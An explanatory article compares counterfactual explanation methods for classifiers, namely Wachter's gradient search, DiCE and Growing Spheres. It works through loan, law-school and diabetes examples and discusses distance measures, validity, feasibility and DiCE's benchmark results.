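# Counterfactual explanations and algorithmic recourse: Wachter, DiCE and Growing Spheres compared

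## What counterfactual explanations and recourse are

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how a person's data would have had to differ for an automated decision about them to be different. Algorithmic recourse is stricter, because it must be a set of actions the person can take to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one. Most research on both concerns models that classify people in lending, hiring, bail and medicine. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026), counterfactuals have become the standard approach in machine learning for helping people understand such decisions and change later ones.

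The models in question are mostly classifiers, which take a list of features, such as income, age and debts, and assign the case to a class, such as "grant" or "refuse". Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. The inputs at which the decision switches form the decision boundary. With two features, this boundary is a line or curve that separates refused applicants from accepted ones. A counterfactual is an input altered so that the model gives the desired decision, which places it across the boundary from the original.

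Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the idea its present form in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, an article about the European Union's data protection law. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant because of an annual income of £30,000, and the explanation is "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." The general form is that the model returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all the others had stayed the same. The applicant doesn't need to know how the model works internally. Even the toy neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained for one demonstration had 941 weights, and commercial networks have millions or more.

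### Three aims, and the one that needs action

Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better result in future. Only the last requires people to alter their circumstances. Huang and Grote distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contesting, which aims to have a past one revoked.

A counterfactual can be useful as an explanation but useless as advice. Wachter and colleagues' network predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and admission test score. For the Black students among their examples, the nearest counterfactuals changed the student's race to white. These counterfactuals show that the predictions for those students depended on race, and a student might complain on that ground, but no student could follow them as advice. A counterfactual that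 leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race played no part, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

Huang and Grote doubt that counterfactuals help people much in contesting decisions. They consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find the data or computation error behind a bad decision, and they suggest letting people test a limited number of their own what-if cases.

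The main theme of *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) is the difference between explanation and advice. The survey separates two questions a refused applicant might ask: what profile would have received the loan, and what actions would have led me to that profile? The first question concerns only the model. Answering the second requires knowing how the applicant's features arise and affect one another. That knowledge is harder to get, so most published methods answer the first.

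### The search for the nearest counterfactual

Those methods nearly all start from one optimisation problem. Write x for the person's actual features, x′ for an altered version, h for the classifier's decision and d for some measure of distance. Then:

minimise d(x, x′) over all x′, subject to h(x′) ≠ h(x)

When there are only two classes, any change of decision produces the desired one. The solution is the nearest counterfactual, which is the valid counterfactual at the smallest distance from the original input. If distance were not minimised, any successful applicant could serve as the counterfactual, and a clerk who was refused a loan could be told that a millionaire with no debts would have received it.

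Two properties recur in the literature: proximity, which is how close a counterfactual is to the original input, and sparsity, which is how few features it changes. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) measures proximity by adding up the absolute sizes of the changes and sparsity by counting the changed features. One counterfactual can be closer to the input than another but less sparse, since ten tiny changes may add up to less than one large one.

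Mannino and Koushik studied this problem in 2000 under an earlier name, inverse classification. They looked for the smallest change that would move a case into a preferred class. In *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017) used the same search to explain classifications. Research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier, solves much the same problem.

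The word "counterfactual" comes from philosophy. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that "if A had been the case, C would have been" is true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds, an account set out in Kment's *Counterfactuals and Explanation* (2006). Lewis's account asks what follows from a supposition. Wachter and colleagues borrowed the idea of the closest possible world but reversed the question, so a counterfactual generator starts from an outcome, such as a granted loan, and looks for the closest supposition that yields it. Both approaches need a standard of closeness. Kment notes that everyday judgements of overall similarity are not adequate, and that one has to decide which respects of similarity count and how heavily. The same decision has to be made when calculating how close a counterfactual is to a loan applicant's actual data.

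### A loan that depends on two features

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use an example small enough to work by hand. A bank computes

score = salary + 5 × balance

and grants the loan if the score reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The score is 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = $200,000, which is $25,000 short.

A salary of $100,000 would close the gap, and so would a balance of $30,000, because each extra dollar in the bank adds five to the score. Every mixture that satisfies

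extra salary + 5 × extra balance = $25,000

also lands exactly on the boundary. Which of these points is nearest? In plain dollars, adding up the changes, the balance wins by 5,000 to 25,000. Under ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance the answer is a mixture of about $962 more salary and $4,808 more balance, at a distance of roughly 4,903. That point is slightly closer than the change of balance alone, but it is less sparse, because the applicant now has two things to change.

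Salaries and balances vary by different amounts across a population, so plain dollars are not an obvious way to compare changes in them. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread. The MAD is the median of the distances between people's values and the feature's median. For salaries of $40,000, $60,000, $75,000, $90,000 and $200,000, the median is $75,000 and the MAD is $15,000, which the $200,000 salary barely affects.

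Suppose salaries among the bank's customers have that MAD of $15,000, so the $25,000 raise counts as a distance of 1.67. If balances have a MAD of $10,000, the extra $5,000 counts as 0.5 and remains the nearest change. If balances cluster tightly, with a MAD of $2,000, the same $5,000 counts as 2.5 and the raise becomes nearest. The two changes are equally distant when the balance MAD is $3,000, one fifth of the salary MAD. Which change is nearest therefore depends on how distance is measured, even when the applicant, the bank's rule and the two options stay the same.

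Scaling can matter far more than this. In one example from Wachter and colleagues, a law student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3, and the network predicted below-average results. With unscaled distances, the nearest counterfactual with an average prediction had a test score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual American maximum. The unscaled distance counted a point of either feature equally, even though grades span a few points and test scores span dozens. When Wachter and colleagues scaled each feature by its spread, the counterfactual had a grade average of 2.9 and a test score of 34.1.

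### Valid, plausible, actionable and feasible

A counterfactual can be bad advice for reasons other than its distance from the original input, and the literature has a separate term for each.

A proposed counterfactual is *valid* if it changes the model's decision. In the loan example, a balance of $30,000 is valid, but a balance of $29,000 is not, because it gives a score of $220,000 and the bank still refuses.

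A counterfactual is *plausible* if it resembles people or cases that occur in the data. The student with a grade average of 8.4 produced the desired output from the network but resembles nobody in the data. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues find three versions of this requirement in use: each value must lie in its permitted range, the whole profile must lie where data are dense, or the profile must match or resemble an actual case.

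A feature is *actionable* if the person can change it directly, as with a bank balance. An immutable feature, such as place of birth, cannot change at all. A credit score is mutable, because steady repayment will raise it, but it is not actionable, because nobody can set it directly.

A change is *feasible* if this person can make it from their current situation. Even when a feature can change, some changes to it may be impossible. For example, a person can earn a doctorate but cannot go back to not having one. *ElliCE* (2026), a recourse generator, handles such cases by limiting features to permitted ranges, so that education cannot fall, for instance. Changes can also be incompatible with one another. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), who introduced DiCE in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, warn that a program that alters features independently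 may propose a higher degree together with a lower age.

A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles real cases, and feasible if the person can act to reach it. The survey by Karimi and colleagues illustrates the difference with a doctoral student from the Middle East whom the United States refuses a visa for a conference. The counterfactual "the same student, born in another country" is plausible, because students from elsewhere with the same field and record do get visas, but the student can't change where they were born. A series of feasible steps can also lead to an implausible profile, one unlike almost anything in the model's training data.

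Papers use feasibility and related terms differently. Karimi and colleagues' survey puts actionability and feasibility under one heading. Mothilal and colleagues count proximity and sparsity as aspects of feasibility. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* defines a recourse as a feasible counterfactual that is also close and sparse, and treats plausibility as desirable but not required.

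### From a profile to a set of actions

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned these distinctions into a different optimisation problem. Write a for an action, meaning a list of changes to features, and A(x) for the set of actions that are feasible for a person with features x:

minimise cost(a; x) over all a in A(x), subject to h(x + a) being the desired decision

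The search now covers only changes the person can make, and if it provably has no solution, the person has no recourse under that model. Ustun and colleagues present the solutions as a "flipset", a list of changes that would each flip the decision. In their invented example, one entry is for the applicant to open both a savings account and a retirement account.

Cost has also replaced distance, and the two can differ. Distance is usually the same in both directions, but Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that spending $500 is easier than saving it.

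Like the first problem, the expression x + a holds fixed every feature that the person doesn't act on. But someone who gets a raise may well save part of it, which changes their savings as well as their income. Accounting for such effects requires a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on its causes and on background factors. An action then becomes an intervention, which sets one feature to a chosen value and changes the features that depend on it accordingly. Nearly all of this work also relies on the assumption that the bank will still be using the same model when the applicant returns.

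### What a method needs and what it returns

A program that searches for counterfactuals needs some access to the model. With query access, it can submit altered applications and see only the outputs, "grant" or "refuse". With gradient access, it can also compute how the score changes with each feature. In the loan example the gradient is 1 for salary and 5 for balance, so raising either one raises the score, and a dollar of balance counts five times as much as a dollar of salary. With queries alone, the program has to find the boundary by trial and error. However, query access works with any classifier, including decision trees and random forests, whose outputs jump from one value to another and so give no useful gradient. It is also easier to obtain, though Karimi and colleagues consider it unlikely in their survey that an organisation would give outsiders its training data, its model's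 parameters or even unlimited queries.

All three methods return altered profiles and leave the reader to work out which actions would achieve them. Wachter and colleagues' method uses gradient descent to find one nearby point, so it needs access to the model's gradients. DiCE, in its original form, also needs gradient access, and it returns as many counterfactuals as the user asks for, chosen to differ from one another. Growing Spheres, by Laugel and colleagues, needs only query access to the model and no data beyond the input itself. It samples at random outward from that input, returns one close point on the other side of the decision boundary, and presents the difference between the two as the explanation.

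## The Wachter method: one nearby point found by gradient descent

Wachter and colleagues' method finds a counterfactual by minimising a single expression:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score, y′ is the score that the altered input should reach, and d is the altered input's distance from the original input x. The first term grows as the score moves away from y′, and the positive number λ sets how heavily that term is weighted relative to distance.

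The method is closely related to the way neural networks learn. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until its errors are small. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. They found that any optimiser able to train the model could also do this, and they used Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable. The procedure is:

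1. Fix the trained model, the target y′ and a starting value of λ.
2. Fill x′ with random values.
3. Compute how the expression changes with each feature of x′, move each feature a small step in the direction that lowers the expression, and repeat until it stops falling.
4. If the score is still too far from y′, raise λ and minimise again.
5. Restart from other random values and keep the best result.

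Formally, the method minimises over x′ and maximises over λ. If a candidate misses the target by any amount, the expression grows without limit as λ increases, so only candidates that hit the target exactly keep it finite. Raising λ in stages approximates this maximisation.

The search does not start with a very large λ because large values make it unstable, as Russell (2019) warns in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, a follow-up to the original article. In the loan example, the profiles that score exactly $225,000 lie on a line. With a large λ, the expression rises steeply on both sides of this line and changes only slightly along it. The search therefore tends to bounce across the line and makes little progress towards the nearest point on it.

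### A distance that favours changing few features

As a first choice, to refine for each task, Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance:

d(x, x′) = the sum, over all features k, of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

A sum of absolute changes is called the L1 or Manhattan distance. This distance puts the features on a common scale, and minimising it tends to leave most features unchanged, a property called sparsity.

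The loan example from Karimi and colleagues shows why. The bank's score is salary + 5 × balance, and the applicant is $25,000 short. If the MAD is $20,000 for salaries and $6,600 for balances, the $25,000 raise has a distance of 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25. The extra $5,000 in the bank is nearer, with a distance of 5,000 / 6,600 = 0.76.

Changing both salary and balance does no better than changing balance alone. One unit of distance in salary is $20,000, which adds $20,000 to the score. One unit in balance is $6,600, which adds 5 × $6,600 = $33,000. Closing any part of the gap with salary therefore takes more distance than closing it with balance.

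The same reasoning applies to any linear score, meaning one that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight w_k and adds up the results. One unit of distance in feature k changes the score by |w_k| × MAD_k. Let M be the largest of these products, and let δ_k be the change in feature k. Then:

change in score = Σ w_k δ_k ≤ Σ (|w_k| × MAD_k) × (|δ_k| / MAD_k) ≤ M × d(x, x′)

Closing a gap of G therefore takes a distance of at least G / M. The only way to achieve that minimum is to change just the feature with the largest |weight| × MAD or, if several features tie, any of them alone or in combination. In the loan example, M is $33,000 and G / M is 0.76, the distance of the balance route. *The Strategic Perceptron* (2020), which studies people who alter their features to get a better classification, also relies on the fact that, with a linear classifier and this kind of distance, changing a single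 feature is always among a person's best options.

Squared distances instead tend to spread the change across features, because the first small change to a feature adds almost nothing to the distance and each further change adds more. With the same two MADs, minimising the sum of squared scaled changes would produce a counterfactual in which the applicant has about $6,716 more salary and $3,657 more in the bank.

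The single-feature result holds only if that feature can change enough. If the applicant could add at most $3,000 to the balance, that would cover $15,000 of the missing score, and a $10,000 raise would have to cover the rest, for a total distance of 0.95. The method also doesn't account for what people can change, so it would change age if age had the largest product.

### Why the search stops short of the target

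For any finite λ, the minimum in the loan example lies just on the wrong side of the boundary. Let r be the gap that remains, in thousands of dollars. Only the balance changes, and each unit of distance closes 33 thousand of the gap, so the expression becomes:

λr² + (25 − r) / 33

It is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives 2λr = 1/33, or r = 1/(66λ). At λ = 0.01, the remaining gap is about $1,515 and the method proposes a balance of $29,697. At λ = 1, the gap is about $15 and the proposed balance is $29,997. The bank refuses both. If λ is below about 0.0006, the formula gives a gap larger than the original $25,000, so the minimum is at the original balance.

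The squared penalty causes this shortfall. Close to the target, the penalty is so small that removing the rest of it lowers the loss by less than the extra distance raises it. Raising λ reduces the shortfall but never eliminates it.

Programs therefore need a rule for when the score is close enough to the target. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018), an early use of the method in lending, raises λ until the score is within a chosen tolerance of the target. If the target is the decision threshold, the lender may still refuse some profiles within that tolerance.

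A simple remedy is to aim slightly past the boundary. With a target of $225,100 and λ = 1, the search stops $15 short, at $225,085, and the proposed balance of about $30,017 is valid. The margin past the boundary has to be larger than this shortfall. At λ = 0.01 the shortfall is more than $100, so a target $100 past the boundary would still produce a refusal.

Another option is to stop as soon as the decision is safely different. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) ends its searches when the predicted probability of the desired class reaches a chosen threshold. rocelib, a Python library of recourse methods, stops once the probability passes 0.5 by 0.001. However, the first point across the boundary may not be the nearest, because early steps often change several features at once and only later steps undo the unnecessary changes.

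Software labelled as Wachter's method can differ considerably from the original. By default, rocelib keeps λ fixed, starts from the person's actual features without random restarts, and adds up unscaled changes. Seldon's *Counterfactual Instances* documents another library, which applies λ to the distance term. Its search therefore lowers λ until counterfactuals appear, then looks for the largest λ that still produces one. The default target is a probability of 1 with a tolerance of 0.05, so the search accepts only inputs to which the model gives the desired class with a probability of at least 0.95. These may be much farther away than the nearest counterfactual.

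The search also depends on whether f is a probability or a logit (log-odds). *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares the method with attacks on classifiers and uses the logit, for which a target of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. If f is the probability, the gradient can almost vanish for people whose predicted probability of a favourable outcome is close to 0. At a probability of 0.001, the probability changes only about a thousandth as fast as the logit, so the distance term can outweigh the prediction term and keep the search near its starting point.

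### Law students under three distances

In their main experiment, Wachter and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each to predict law students' first-year grades. A predicted score of 0 meant an average first-year result, and the counterfactuals had to reach that score. The data recorded race as 1 for Black students and 0 for white students.

They compared three distances. The first added up the squared changes. The second divided each squared change by the feature's standard deviation before adding. The third was the L1 distance scaled by the MAD. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3, a test score of 28.0 and a predicted result of −0.77. The counterfactuals for this student were:

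| Distance | Race free to take any value | Race limited to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared, unscaled | grades 3.5, test 28.1, race −0.3 | grades 5.3, test 28.9, race 0 |
| Squared, scaled by standard deviation | grades 3.5, test 39.8, race 0.4 | grades 3.4, test 33.4, race 0 |
| L1, scaled by MAD | grades 3.3, test 34.4, race 0.1 | grades 3.3, test 33.5, race 0 |

The race values in the middle column are meaningless, but the network accepts any number as input, so nothing in the expression rules them out. Restricting race to the range 0 to 1 would exclude −0.3 but still allow 0.4. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice, once with race clamped at 0 and once at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual.

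With race clamped, the search under unscaled distance changed other features to reach the target score and again produced an impossible grade average. With the L1 distance, the grade average stayed the same for all five students in the experiment. The proof above covers only linear scores, but the tendency to change few features also appeared in this network.

Clamping becomes impractical when there are many such features, because every combination of values needs its own run. Russell estimated that a full set of counterfactuals for a home-equity credit dataset from the scoring company FICO would take about 4 million runs. Scaling by the MAD also fails for features that are either 0 or 1. Only 6% of the law students were Black, so the median for race is 0 and most students are at a distance of 0 from it. The MAD is therefore 0 too, and dividing by it is impossible. Russell notes that this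 happens with every 0/1 feature and uses a multiple of the standard deviation for them instead.

Russell also repeated the experiment on the same five students, using a logistic regression instead of the network and an exact solver instead of gradient descent. For the student in the table, the only counterfactual changed the test score to 31.6 and race to white. Two features changed even though the model was linear, because race can change only from 1 to 0 and the rest of the required change in the model's output had to come from the test score.

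For two white students with above-average predictions, the rerun produced several counterfactuals each, which revealed an effect of race that the single answers had hidden. In the original experiment, the nearest counterfactual for one of them only lowered the test score to 34.0. In Russell's list for the same student, changing race to Black was enough on its own to bring the prediction below average. The two models differ, so this is not a direct comparison, but Russell notes that the original distance penalised changes of race heavily because Black students were so rare in the data, and that the nearest counterfactuals might never have shown a weaker racial bias.

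### Diabetes risk with capped features

In a second experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a similar network on eight features, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, to predict the risk of diabetes among women of Pima heritage. They looked for feature values that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, using the L1 distance scaled by the MAD and keeping every feature within the range found in the training data.

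For two of the women, the counterfactual changed only the two-hour serum insulin level, to 154.3 for one and 169.5 for the other. For a third, it changed both the plasma glucose concentration, to 158.3, and the insulin level, to 160.5. All three counterfactuals had a score of 0.51. The third shows that the method can still change two features when the model is not linear or a cap restricts the change.

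Wachter and colleagues compare these statements to the risk factors that doctors already quote to patients, such as a body mass index above 40. The explanations are short and easy to check, but they are incomplete as advice because a patient cannot set her insulin level directly. The caps limit each feature separately, so they prevent impossible values but not unlikely combinations of possible values.

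### What the method requires and what can go wrong

The method requires a score that changes smoothly with the features, a way to compute its gradient, and a scale for every feature. The scales usually come from the training data or summary statistics about it. When the model can only be queried, Seldon's software estimates the gradient by changing each feature slightly and measuring how the predicted probabilities change. This takes many queries, and it fails if the model returns only "grant" or "refuse", since a tiny change rarely alters the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)*, a university lecture from Interpretable Machine Learning, describes a version that replaces gradient descent with Nelder-Mead, an optimiser that compares the expression's value at a small group of points. The lecture also lists the lack of a principled way to set λ as a weakness of the method.

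For a linear score, the expression has no local minima apart from the overall minimum, as Russell notes, so restarts all lead to the same answer. For a network, the expression can have other local minima, so restarts may lead to different answers. Suppose a network's score rises with the balance up to $27,000, then dips, and passes the threshold only at $40,000. A search that starts at $25,000 can settle near $27,000, because every small step from there increases the expression. Raising λ doesn't help, since it magnifies the dip as well. A random restart on the far side of the dip might succeed, but no fixed number of restarts guarantees finding the nearest counterfactual, or even a valid one. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) report that 84.6% of the method's counterfactuals were valid in their tests, and they attribute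 the failures to local minima.

Users therefore need to run each proposed counterfactual through the model before showing it to anyone. This check shows whether the counterfactual is valid, but not whether a closer one exists.

### Why the authors used no causal model

The method treats features as if they were independent. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that counterfactuals can help people look for mistakes in their own data, and that it is reasonable to treat such mistakes as independent.

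Wachter et al. add that the L1 distance suits the search for data errors that could explain a decision, because it corresponds to errors that follow a Laplace distribution. Under that distribution, the probability of an error of size |δ| is proportional to exp(−|δ|/b), where b is the typical size of an error. The probabilities of independent errors multiply, so the most probable set of errors is the one with the smallest sum of |δ_k|/b_k. If the MADs serve as the scales b_k, this sum is the distance that the method uses, and the nearest counterfactual is the most likely set of mistakes that could account for the decision. The weak point is the choice of scale, because the MAD measures how much people differ from one another, which is a poor guide to how often or how badly they mistype their data.

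Their other reason is that an accurate causal model is difficult to build and to explain to the public. They doubt that organisations could model how age, body mass index and number of pregnancies depend on one another and then explain this to a lay audience, and they suggest that the effort may be irrelevant anyway. They accept that causal counterfactuals might help experts, such as doctors deciding on a treatment, but they aimed to show how much is possible with minimal assumptions.

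The argument from data errors is sound for checking records. If the bank recorded a balance of $25,000 when the account held $30,000, correcting the entry does not change the applicant's salary. The argument does not extend to recourse, because a raise may also increase the applicant's savings.

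## DiCE: a set of different counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues' method gives the loan applicant one suggestion, to have $5,000 more in the bank, which doesn't help someone who cannot save but expects a promotion. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) returns several counterfactuals that differ from one another. Mothilal and colleagues argue that this variety makes it more likely that the person can act on at least one. They cite studies in which people benefited from varied results in search engines and recommendation systems, but they did not test whether people also benefit from varied counterfactuals.

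DiCE searches for a whole set of counterfactuals at once, using an objective that rewards differences between them. Restarting Wachter's search from different random points is simpler, but the restarts often find the same counterfactual.

### The objective and its determinant

For a set of k counterfactuals c₁, …, c_k, DiCE minimises:

(1/k) Σ hinge(c_i) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(c_i, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The hinge term penalises counterfactuals that don't get the desired decision by a sufficient margin. The middle term is the counterfactuals' average distance from the original input x. The last term, which DiCE subtracts, measures how much the counterfactuals differ from each other. Mothilal and colleagues tried a grid of weights and chose λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1 for every input. Wachter's λ can end at a different value for each person, and Mothilal and colleagues thought it was a problem to give people explanations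 produced with different settings.

For continuous features, the distance is the average change, with each change divided by that feature's MAD. For categorical features, such as occupation, it is the share that differ. A new degree therefore counts the same as a new occupation, although Mothilal and colleagues note that a degree is harder to get. Users can set their own weights.

K is a table with one row and one column for each counterfactual. The entry for a pair is 1/(1 + their distance), which is 1 for identical counterfactuals and close to 0 for very different ones. With two counterfactuals at distance d from each other, the determinant is:

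det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + d)²

For two counterfactuals, the determinant of K is 0 when they coincide and 0.75 when they are 1 apart, and it approaches 1 as they separate further. In a larger set, a single duplicate makes two rows of K equal, so the determinant is 0 however far away the other counterfactuals are. The average distance between pairs, by contrast, can still be high when two of three counterfactuals are identical, if the third is far away.

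The loan example again uses MADs of $20,000 for salary and $6,600 for balance. The table compares two pairs of counterfactuals. All the profiles score exactly $225,000, so the hinge term is the same for both pairs and the table leaves it out.

| Pair | Average distance from the applicant | Distance between the two | Determinant | 0.5 × average distance − determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 more salary; $5,000 more balance | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
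| $5,000 more balance; $4,751 more balance with $1,245 more salary | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

DiCE selects the pair with the lower total, so it returns the raise and the larger balance as separate options. Without the diversity term, the near-copies would have the lower total, 0.19 compared with 0.25. Any diversity weight above about 0.09 reverses that order.

The same formula shows how much proximity DiCE gives up for variety. Suppose one of two counterfactuals moves a small distance ε away from both the applicant and the other counterfactual. The distance term rises by 0.25ε, and the determinant rises by 2ε/(1 + d)³, which is the larger increase as long as the distance d between the counterfactuals is below 1. Apart from any effect on the hinge term, then, moving the two apart improves the objective until they are about 1 apart, even if both were already valid and closer to the applicant.

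At larger distances, the determinant differs little from one set to another. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) reports average determinants of 0.976 and 0.979 for DiCE on two datasets, although the average distance between pairs was 21.7 on one and 38.6 on the other.

### A margin past the decision boundary

When the desired class is 1, the hinge term for each counterfactual is:

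hinge(c) = max(0, 1 − logit of c)

For class 0, the sign of the logit is reversed. At the decision boundary, the probability is 0.5, the logit is 0 and the penalty is still 1. The penalty falls to zero only when the logit reaches 1, a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

The search therefore tends to continue past the boundary. Suppose the bank's model has a logit of 0 at a score of $225,000, and the logit rises by 1 for each further $10,000. The penalty disappears at $235,000. Reaching that score takes $7,000 more in the bank or a $35,000 raise, compared with $5,000 or $25,000 to reach the boundary. Another $1,000 in the bank lowers the penalty by 0.5 and raises the weighted distance by only about 0.04, so the search continues to $235,000.

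Wachter's squared penalty makes the search stop slightly short of its target. DiCE's hinge penalty keeps the same slope until it reaches zero, which gives the counterfactuals a safety margin but requires larger changes.

Mothilal and colleagues chose the hinge loss to prevent even larger changes. A loss that measures the distance from a predicted probability of 1 keeps falling as the input moves further, long after the decision has switched. When they tried such a loss, continuous features could reach their maximum values.

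### From gradient steps to a finished profile

Gradient descent changes numbers by small amounts, but a feature such as marital status has only categories. DiCE uses one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the others. During the search, these columns can take any value between 0 and 1. A penalty keeps the sum of each feature's columns close to 1, though a profile that is 0.6 "single" and 0.4 "married" also meets that condition. At the end, DiCE picks the category with the highest value. This rounding can change the model's decision, so the rounded profile needs its own validity check.

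Users can restrict the search by setting a permitted range for a feature, such as an income of at most $200,000, or by listing the features that may change. The gradient code in the DiCE library, hosted by the open-source project InterpretML, sets the gradient of every fixed feature to zero. After each step, it moves any value outside its range back to the nearest limit. By default every feature may change, including race and sex, so users have to exclude these.

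In the original version, all k counterfactuals start from random values. The search stops when the objective has stopped improving and the counterfactuals are valid, or after 5,000 steps. The objective can have local minima, so the search can reach that limit without a fully valid set. The library saves valid sets it finds along the way and returns one if the final set is not fully valid.

The library also starts its gradient mode near the person's actual features by default, unlike the original method. It sums the feature distances inside the determinant instead of averaging them, which would change the two determinants in the loan example from 0.75 and 0.09 to 0.89 and 0.17.

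DiCE's objective has no term for sparsity. Instead, a separate step after the search moves continuous features that changed only slightly back towards their original values, as long as the counterfactual's decision stays the same. A change counts as slight if it exceeds neither the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD) nor the 10th percentile of people's absolute distances from the feature's median, excluding people exactly at the median.

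Suppose DiCE proposes $7,000 more in the bank and an $800 raise, and the limit for salary is $1,000. The step removes the raise because the bank still grants the loan without it, at a score of $235,000. The $7,000 stays because it exceeds the balance's MAD of $6,600. Unnecessary changes to categorical features also stay, since the step covers only continuous ones.

InterpretML's *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base* includes two ways to do this. One moves the value back in small steps, and the other uses binary search, repeatedly halving the interval that contains the point where the prediction switches. Binary search is faster for features with a wide range, but it relies on the prediction moving in only one direction as the feature changes.

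### Tests on four datasets

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four public datasets. For each dataset, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer to predict one outcome: whether a person earns more than $50,000 (Adult-Income), whether a borrower repays (LendingClub), whether a borrower is a good credit risk (German-Credit), or whether a bail applicant reoffends (COMPAS). The networks' accuracies ranged from 66% to 82%. The researchers then drew 500 random test inputs and requested up to ten counterfactuals for each.

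The DiCE paper compares DiCE with a single search like Wachter's, the same search restarted from k random points, and DiCE with its diversity weight set to zero. For logistic regression models, it also compares DiCE with Russell's exact solver, which works only for linear models.

Nearly 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on all four datasets, however many were requested. Duplicates count only once in this measure, so ten copies of one valid profile would score 10%. COMPAS was the hardest dataset for the other methods, probably because only one of its five features is continuous. When ten counterfactuals were requested on COMPAS, most results from the restarted search were duplicates or invalid, and none of the alternatives to DiCE found more than six for any input.

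On LendingClub, restarts also produced almost 100% valid and distinct counterfactuals, but this depended on the loan grade, a summary of risk that the lender assigns. When Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2021) held the most influential feature (usually the grade) fixed in a follow-up, *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, restarts failed to produce several distinct counterfactuals for many inputs. This is closer to the situation in which borrowers would need advice, since they cannot set their own grade.

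DiCE's sets were also the most varied on nearly every measure. On LendingClub with ten counterfactuals, the average difference in continuous features was up to eleven times that of the alternatives. This is less surprising than the validity result, since only DiCE had a term that rewarded variety. However, DiCE's counterfactuals were farther from the original inputs. Restoring the original values of features that had changed only slightly brought the counterfactuals somewhat closer to the inputs, but reduced the number of features in which they differed from one another.

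On the logistic regressions, DiCE found more valid counterfactuals than Russell's solver, and they were more varied. On Adult-Income and LendingClub they were also closer to the inputs and sparser. Those averages cover only the inputs for which the solver returned the full number requested. On COMPAS the solver never returned more than four counterfactuals.

### Varied options that nobody can follow

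One input from Adult-Income was a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education who worked 45 hours a week in a service job. DiCE returned four profiles with a predicted income above $50,000:

- a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree
- a self-employed 34-year-old woman with a doctorate
- a married 47-year-old woman who works 33 hours a week in a white-collar job
- a married 22-year-old woman with a professional degree who works 57 hours a week.

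The set is varied, but the woman can't become a 65-year-old man, and she can't earn a professional degree without getting older. Mothilal and colleagues attribute the suggestion to marry to a correlation in the data, where married people tend to have higher incomes. They expect users to look at a first set, say what they can't change and ask for a new one.

Mothilal and colleagues also propose a filter. A user supplies rules, such as "more education requires a higher age", and DiCE discards counterfactuals that break them. In their test, this removed more than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education. Filtering can leave few options or none, and the researchers note that applying the rules during the search would be more efficient.

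Later work combines diversity with plausibility. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) keeps DiCE's determinant but adds terms for sparsity and plausibility to the objective. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* adds rules that exclude impossible combinations of values. On most datasets, its sets were about as varied as DiCE's, measured by average distance between pairs. The shortfall was largest where the rules allowed little variation.

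### A test of understanding without people

Mothilal and colleagues also wanted to know whether a few counterfactuals help someone predict how the model treats similar cases. In place of a person, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier whose only examples were the original input and the counterfactuals. It gives each new case the label of the most similar example.

For each input, they sampled 1,000 random points within each of three distances, 0.5, 1 and 2 MADs, and compared the nearest-neighbour classifier's labels with the model's decisions. They did the same for LIME, a widely used method that explains a decision by fitting a linear model to the model's outputs on altered inputs. LIME used 5,000 altered inputs, while the nearest-neighbour classifier had at most 11 examples.

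The main measure was the F1 score for the desired class, which combines precision (the share of cases labelled favourable that are favourable) with recall (the share of favourable cases that the classifier finds). On Adult-Income, with four counterfactuals and a radius of 0.5 MAD, DiCE scored 0.44 and LIME 0.19. DiCE also scored higher in most other settings. An exception was LendingClub with ten counterfactuals at the same radius, where DiCE missed many favourable cases and scored below LIME.

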